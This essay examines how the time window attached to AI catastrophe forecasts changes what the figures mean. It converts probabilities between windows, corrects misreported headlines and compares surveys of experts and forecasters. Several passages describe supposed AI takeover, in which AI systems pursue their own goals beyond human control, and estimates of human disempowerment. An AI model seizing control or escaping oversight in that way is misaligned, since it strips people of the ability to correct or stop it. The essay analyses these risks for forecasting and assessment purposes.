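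AI models can vary their answers by date. Those in the Automated AI Risk Outlook gave much higher figures for 2100 than for 2030. A researcher could test whether models also do this when they see only one date by repeating Kauk's study with "within the next ten years" added to some prompts and "within the next 100 years" to others. Collecting the answers should be quick, since Kauk did it in a day.

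### When does a figure belong to its window?

We can have most confidence in a figure when the same person also gave one for another date. The tournament's participants clearly distinguished 2030 from 2100, and the AI researchers distinguished two years from 30. Seeing several dates may make people spread out their answers more than they otherwise would, but they at least have to consider how the risk grows over time.

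A single figure for a long window deserves less trust. When the 2023 survey asked about the next 100 years, respondents may have estimated the risk for a century, for all time or for their own lifetimes. Their answers support the claim that the median AI researcher sees at least a 5% chance of catastrophe eventually, but dividing by ten to get the risk for a decade would be justified only if the researchers had a full century in mind and believed the risk was spread evenly across it.

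An inexpensive survey could settle much of this. It would ask some people only a ten-year question, some only a 100-year question, and the rest both. If the two single-question groups gave similar answers, but people asked both questions gave very different answers for the two windows, then estimates for a single window, including those from earlier surveys, would be poor evidence about timing.

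## How are windows such as ten years, two decades or 2100 chosen and compared?

Jacob Coxon wrote in his September 2026 resignation post that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger's window runs to September 2036, several years after Coxon's ends in 2029 or 2030. Neither gave a probability for the earlier date.

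Some reports attached Hubinger's percentage to Coxon's date. Chen (2026) makes this mistake in the headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, but quotes Hubinger's window correctly in the article. Shendruk also attached the percentage to Coxon's date. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both researchers' phrases, but its opening sentence says the researchers warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which matches only Coxon's date.

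At a constant rate, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year, or 4.4% by the end of 2030. A 10% chance by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year, or 22% over ten years. If "by 2030" means before 2030 begins, the risk is 3.2% a year, or 27% over ten years. The misreported figure therefore implies at least twice the risk. Hubinger may believe the risk is about that high, since "more than 10%" has no upper limit and most of the danger could come early, but readers can't tell from the post.

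### Why choose one length over another?

People choose a window partly based on when they expect dangerous AI to arrive. Someone who doesn't expect superintelligence before 2060 should give almost no risk for the next ten years, even if they think it would be very dangerous. Their estimate would reflect that belief only over a longer window.

Governments choose periods they can plan for. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, but of malicious threats, such as cyberattacks, over only two, because those threats can change much faster. When an earlier review extended the period for accidents and natural hazards to five years, the government said officials could assess those risks "with confidence" that far ahead.

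The register has no likelihood score for the overall impact of AI because it treats AI as a *chronic* risk, one that causes gradual harm over many years, and the government assesses those separately. But the register's scoring system shows how much the period matters. At a constant rate, a 10% chance over ten years is 5.1% over five years, which would just reach the 5–25% band, alongside a future pandemic. Over two years, the period used for malicious risks, it is 2.1%, which belongs in the band below. An AI catastrophe would therefore get a lower score if officials classed it as malicious, even if they thought it no less likely.

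In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, codified in *Title 6* of the U.S. Code, uses a much longer period. It requires expert estimates of cumulative catastrophic and existential risk "in the next 30 years", with a new report every ten years. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), prepared under that law, also considers how each risk will change in the next decade. The 30-year window includes most of the dates at which people now expect advanced AI, but the second report is not due until 2033, and some of the warnings below are about the years before then.

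The law also defines existential risk more narrowly than people usually define the "doom" in p(doom). The definition, which Pielke quotes in *Global Existential Risks*, covers risks that could result in human extinction. Permanent AI control that left people alive would have to count as a global catastrophe instead.

Other windows are based on human lifetimes. A child born in 2026 will be 74 in 2100, so "by 2100" roughly means "in the lifetime of today's children". In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see it.

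Paul Christiano used his listeners' lifetimes as the window, without naming a year. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, reported by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he said that for most people in the room "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". This can be true even if the probability is below one half, because an AI accident only has to be more likely than any other single cause of death, such as cancer. The length of the window varies with the listener, because a student may have 60 years left and a retired professor 15.

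Short windows let people check forecasts sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who answer new questions every month. One question was when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't settle the question, because Anthropic had already released the models.

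### Are two decades long enough?

Two decades is a natural compromise between a planning period and a lifetime. An older British national security assessment looked 20 years ahead, according to the UK government's *Fact Sheet 2*, although ministers set its top priorities for only the next five years. For AI, a two-decade window starting now ends in 2046. Whether it covers most of the danger depends on when advanced AI arrives.

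In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. The median answer was 2033 and the latest was 2045, so all of them thought AGI was at least as likely as not to arrive within two decades. Their median year for a 25% chance was 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Drawing a straight line between the experts' 2039 and 2050 figures gives about a 41% chance by the end of 2046, on the same assumption. Multiplying that by the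 80% chance of agreement before 2100 gives an overall chance of about 33% by the end of 2046.

The two groups' forecasts used different definitions of AGI. The safety leaders' definition was AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical work. The panel's definition excluded physical work but required AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every other occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Most of the panel also had to agree that AI had met this standard.

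Even if AGI arrives within the window, the catastrophe could come after it closes. The table shows what share of the danger from AGI would come by the end of 2046, first if all of it comes when AGI arrives and then if it is spread evenly over the following ten years. The safety leaders gave only two dates, so their first row assumes that the yearly chance of AGI after 2033 stays at the level their answers imply for 2031–33, and their second row assumes that it drops to half that level.

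| Timeline | All the danger on arrival | Danger spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders, same yearly chance after 2033 | 91% | 82% |
| Safety leaders, half the yearly chance after 2033 | 79% | 70% |
| Panel's experts, if AGI arrives this century | 41% | 30% |

A two-decade window is therefore good for someone who expects AGI around 2033. On the panel's view, it would leave out more than half of the danger, so a window ending in 2070 or 2100 would be better.

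Other forecasts are between the two. Forecasters at Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes, gave a median of 2039 for superintelligence, with a range from 2028 to 2050. They assumed that nobody slows AI development and no catastrophe interrupts it, so their date would be later without those assumptions. Bensinger and colleagues would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, so they must think it will probably arrive within that time.

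There is some evidence that the panel's dates are too late. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the AI evaluator METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could manage just over three hours. That was most of the year's expected progress, with more than seven months left. A fast year doesn't prove that AGI will come before 2047, since the remaining obstacles could be harder. The safety leaders may be biased towards early dates, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on its dangers and to receive an invitation.

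Every forecaster's timeline covers a range of possible dates. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is known for expecting superintelligence soon, gave an 80% range of 2027 to 2195, so any window of practical length leaves out part of it.

### Windows in the estimates of 2026

Christiano gives the shortest prominent windows. In Toronto he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. He said the chance is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will lower that chance by slowing development.

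A week later, in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he said the risk of takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly more than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down.

These answers are consistent. A coin flip over three years is about 21% a year at a constant rate, which is significantly more than 10%. Without the full-speed assumption, 10% a year adds up to 27% over three years, and the three-year figure should be higher because he said that much of the risk lies beyond the first year. If only superintelligence could take over, his answers also suggest at least a 30% chance of takeover once it exists, because he put the risk above 10% and the chance of building superintelligence at one in three.

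Headlines made Christiano's statements more definite. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned "more like 10% than 1%" into "about 10%", though 6% is also closer to 10% than to 1%. "Next year" could mean the calendar year 2027, while Christiano meant the 12 months from November 2026. In Wells's subheading, AI "will probably kill most of us", but Christiano gave coin-flip odds of a takeover, in which he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

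The institute's panel estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by each of three dates. A catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. These are the experts' median answers if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical work.

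| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute summarizes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but too low for 2030. With rapid progress, the experts' answers imply a yearly risk of about 0.2% until 2050 and half that afterwards. With slow progress, the yearly risk is highest between 2031 and 2050. A forecaster who used only the 2030 figures would therefore overestimate how much rapid progress matters over the century. The 2100 figures alone don't show how early the extra risk begins.

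The panel also answered a question about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. About 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected a positive effect, compared with 42% of the public. We can't infer from these answers how likely they thought a catastrophe was, because someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still see a 10% chance of disaster.

The 59 safety leaders gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also cover engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Several people had trouble with the word "disempowerment". One didn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, and another thought extinction alone was less than 10% likely.

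Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% estimate shows how a time window can disappear when others repeat a forecast. JLW Newsletter's *Hinton Revises His Apocalypse Forecast* (2026), citing a BBC interview, reports it as the chance of a catastrophe within the next 30 years. The interview took place in December 2024, so the window ends in December 2054. But the sentence the newsletter quotes, about AI "taking over", contains no date, and Axios later gave the same 10–20% as the chance of human extinction, with no window. A reader who saw only the Axios report would not know the deadline and might have the wrong outcome.

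Two surveys can use nearly the same window and still not be comparable. The University of Queensland (2026) described a study in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI over the next five years. The experts thought that if nobody acted to reduce these risks, 18 of the 24 were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, which could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. With practical safety measures, the number fell to five.

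If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85%. If they would all happen together or not at all, it could be little more than 10%. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if that happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, for an event that needs far fewer deaths than the Queensland catastrophes. The time window explains almost none of the difference. The Queensland figures may be higher because they assume no action, include political harms, or come from different experts.

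Some percentages given with a time window are shares of survey respondents, not probabilities of catastrophe. In a World Economic Forum survey reported by CNN, nearly two-thirds of respondents expected an "elevated chance of global catastrophes" in the next decade, and about 30% expected an elevated chance in the next two years. All of those respondents could have thought that the chance of catastrophe was small but higher than usual.

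### Fixed dates, rolling windows and curves

A fixed end date, such as 2100, makes it clear when a forecast resolves and gives people who answer in different years the same deadline. But the window gets shorter every year, which matters mostly when the deadline is close. If the yearly risk is constant, a 25% chance before 2100 would fall only to about 22% after ten safe years. By contrast, a forecast made in September 2026 of a 10% chance by the end of 2030 should fall to about 3% by September 2029. Someone who still said 10% then would have raised their implied estimate of the yearly risk from 2.4% to 8%.

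A rolling window, such as "the next ten years", always has the same length, so it is better for tracking whether the danger is growing. If a forecaster gives 5% for the next ten years in 2026 and 10% in 2028, they have become more worried. The 30-year estimates required by the US law work this way, since each new report restarts the period.

Readers can't tell when a rolling window ends unless they know when it began. If a newspaper quotes Hubinger in 2031 without saying when the post appeared, readers will think that the decade ends in 2041. Writing down each end date prevents this mistake. If the old forecasts are also kept, they can be used to test a pessimist who announces a new three-year warning whenever the last one runs out. For example, if someone gives a 50% chance of takeover for each of three consecutive three-year periods, and no takeover happens in those nine years, their forecasts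 implied a one in eight chance of that outcome.

A full curve gives the cumulative probability by every date, so readers can pick their own window. In a 2020 LessWrong thread, people drew such curves for existential catastrophe from any cause. They divided the years up to 2120 into periods, gave each period a probability and assigned the remaining probability to the time after 2120. The average of the first eight curves gave a 19.3% probability of catastrophe before 2120, with the highest annual risk in 2040.

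Several people built their curves by multiplying their probabilities for when AGI would arrive by the chance that it would go badly, often about 50%, and adding a small constant risk from everything else. This method combines the one-time transition with a background hazard rate. Readers can see why a person expects the danger at a particular time, and which part to change if AI advances faster than expected.

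Drawing a curve doesn't make anyone better at forecasting. One participant had little confidence in the timing. Another was uneasy about making the 2030s seven times as dangerous as the 2090s, but saw that treating all distant decades alike would also produce an unreasonable curve. The average forecast put the remaining 80.7% on "after 2120" and "never" combined, so it gave no estimate of the probability of catastrophe over all time. Participants also dated the catastrophe differently. One used the point when it becomes too late to prevent, which could come years before the last human dies.

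A forecaster can also choose a level of risk, such as 10%, and give the date by which the risk reaches it. This is useful for people who have already decided how much risk they would tolerate and want to know how long they have. Similarly, some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that governments should prepare for the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, because waiting for the 50% date would leave them too late half the time.

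Hubinger's statement implies that the risk of extinction reaches 10% before September 2036. The safety leaders' median estimate is a 25% risk before 2100, and the date when it reaches 10% depends almost entirely on how the risk is spread over time. That date is 2053 if the risk is spread evenly, but 2032 if it all comes with the arrival of AGI. For a person who thinks AI has only an 8% chance of ever causing a catastrophe, the risk never reaches 10%.

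For most purposes, two or three fixed dates are a good compromise. The panel's figures for 2030, 2050 and 2100 show whether the risk comes early or late, and they are much easier for a forecaster to produce than a full curve. A single rolling figure is fine for a warning, as long as it includes the date the speaker gave it.

### Comparing two estimates

A reader with two estimates for different windows can compare them in five steps:

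1. Match the outcomes. If one is wider, estimate how much of it belongs to the narrower one.
2. Match the conditions, such as "if AI progress is rapid" or "if nobody acts".
3. Write down the start and end dates, and choose one window for both.
4. Convert the estimates to that window under at least two different curves.
5. Report the whole range, and say what would have to be true for the comparison to come out the other way.

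Hubinger's figure of "more than 10%" is for extinction by AI within ten years, while the safety leaders' median of 25% is for extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause, before 2100. The higher percentage therefore doesn't show that the leaders are more worried.

Nobody asked the leaders how they would divide their 25% among different outcomes, so the reader first has to try several possible shares for extinction. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to literal extinction. A more pessimistic reader might say half.

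Neither estimate assumes that AGI arrives or that its developers behave in a particular way. The leaders' figure includes other causes of catastrophe, but treating all of it as AI risk can only raise their estimate, so it won't exaggerate how far Hubinger's estimate is above theirs.

The shorter window, September 2026 to September 2036, is the better one for the comparison because Hubinger gave no upper limit and said nothing about the years after 2036. The leaders answered seven months before that window starts, which makes little difference over 74 years.

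If the risk runs at a constant rate until 2100, their 25% comes to 3.8% over the ten years. A second curve puts all the risk at the moment AGI arrives. Continuing the leaders' timeline at the same pace after 2033 gives about a 65% chance of AGI by September 2036, so the risk by then is 65% of 25%, or 16%. A third curve spreads the risk evenly over the ten years after AGI, which gives 8%.

| How the leaders' 25% builds up | Extinction or disempowerment by September 2036 | Extinction, if it is half of the risk | Extinction, if it is a quarter |
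|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate until 2100 | 3.8% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Spread over ten years after AGI | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| All when AGI arrives | 16% | 8% | 4% |

For extinction within ten years, the median leader's estimate is therefore between about 1% and 8%, and Hubinger's is above 10%. Hubinger seems more worried than the median leader, although comparing the bare numbers would suggest the opposite.

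The result of the comparison would change only if nearly all of the risk came with AGI *and* extinction made up more than about 60% of that risk. Some of the leaders may believe both. The calculation also combines the group's median risk with its median timeline, though perhaps no one in the group holds both views. People in the survey who expected AGI sooner tended to give somewhat higher risks. Asking the 59 leaders for the chance of extinction by 2036 would give a single number and make the table unnecessary.
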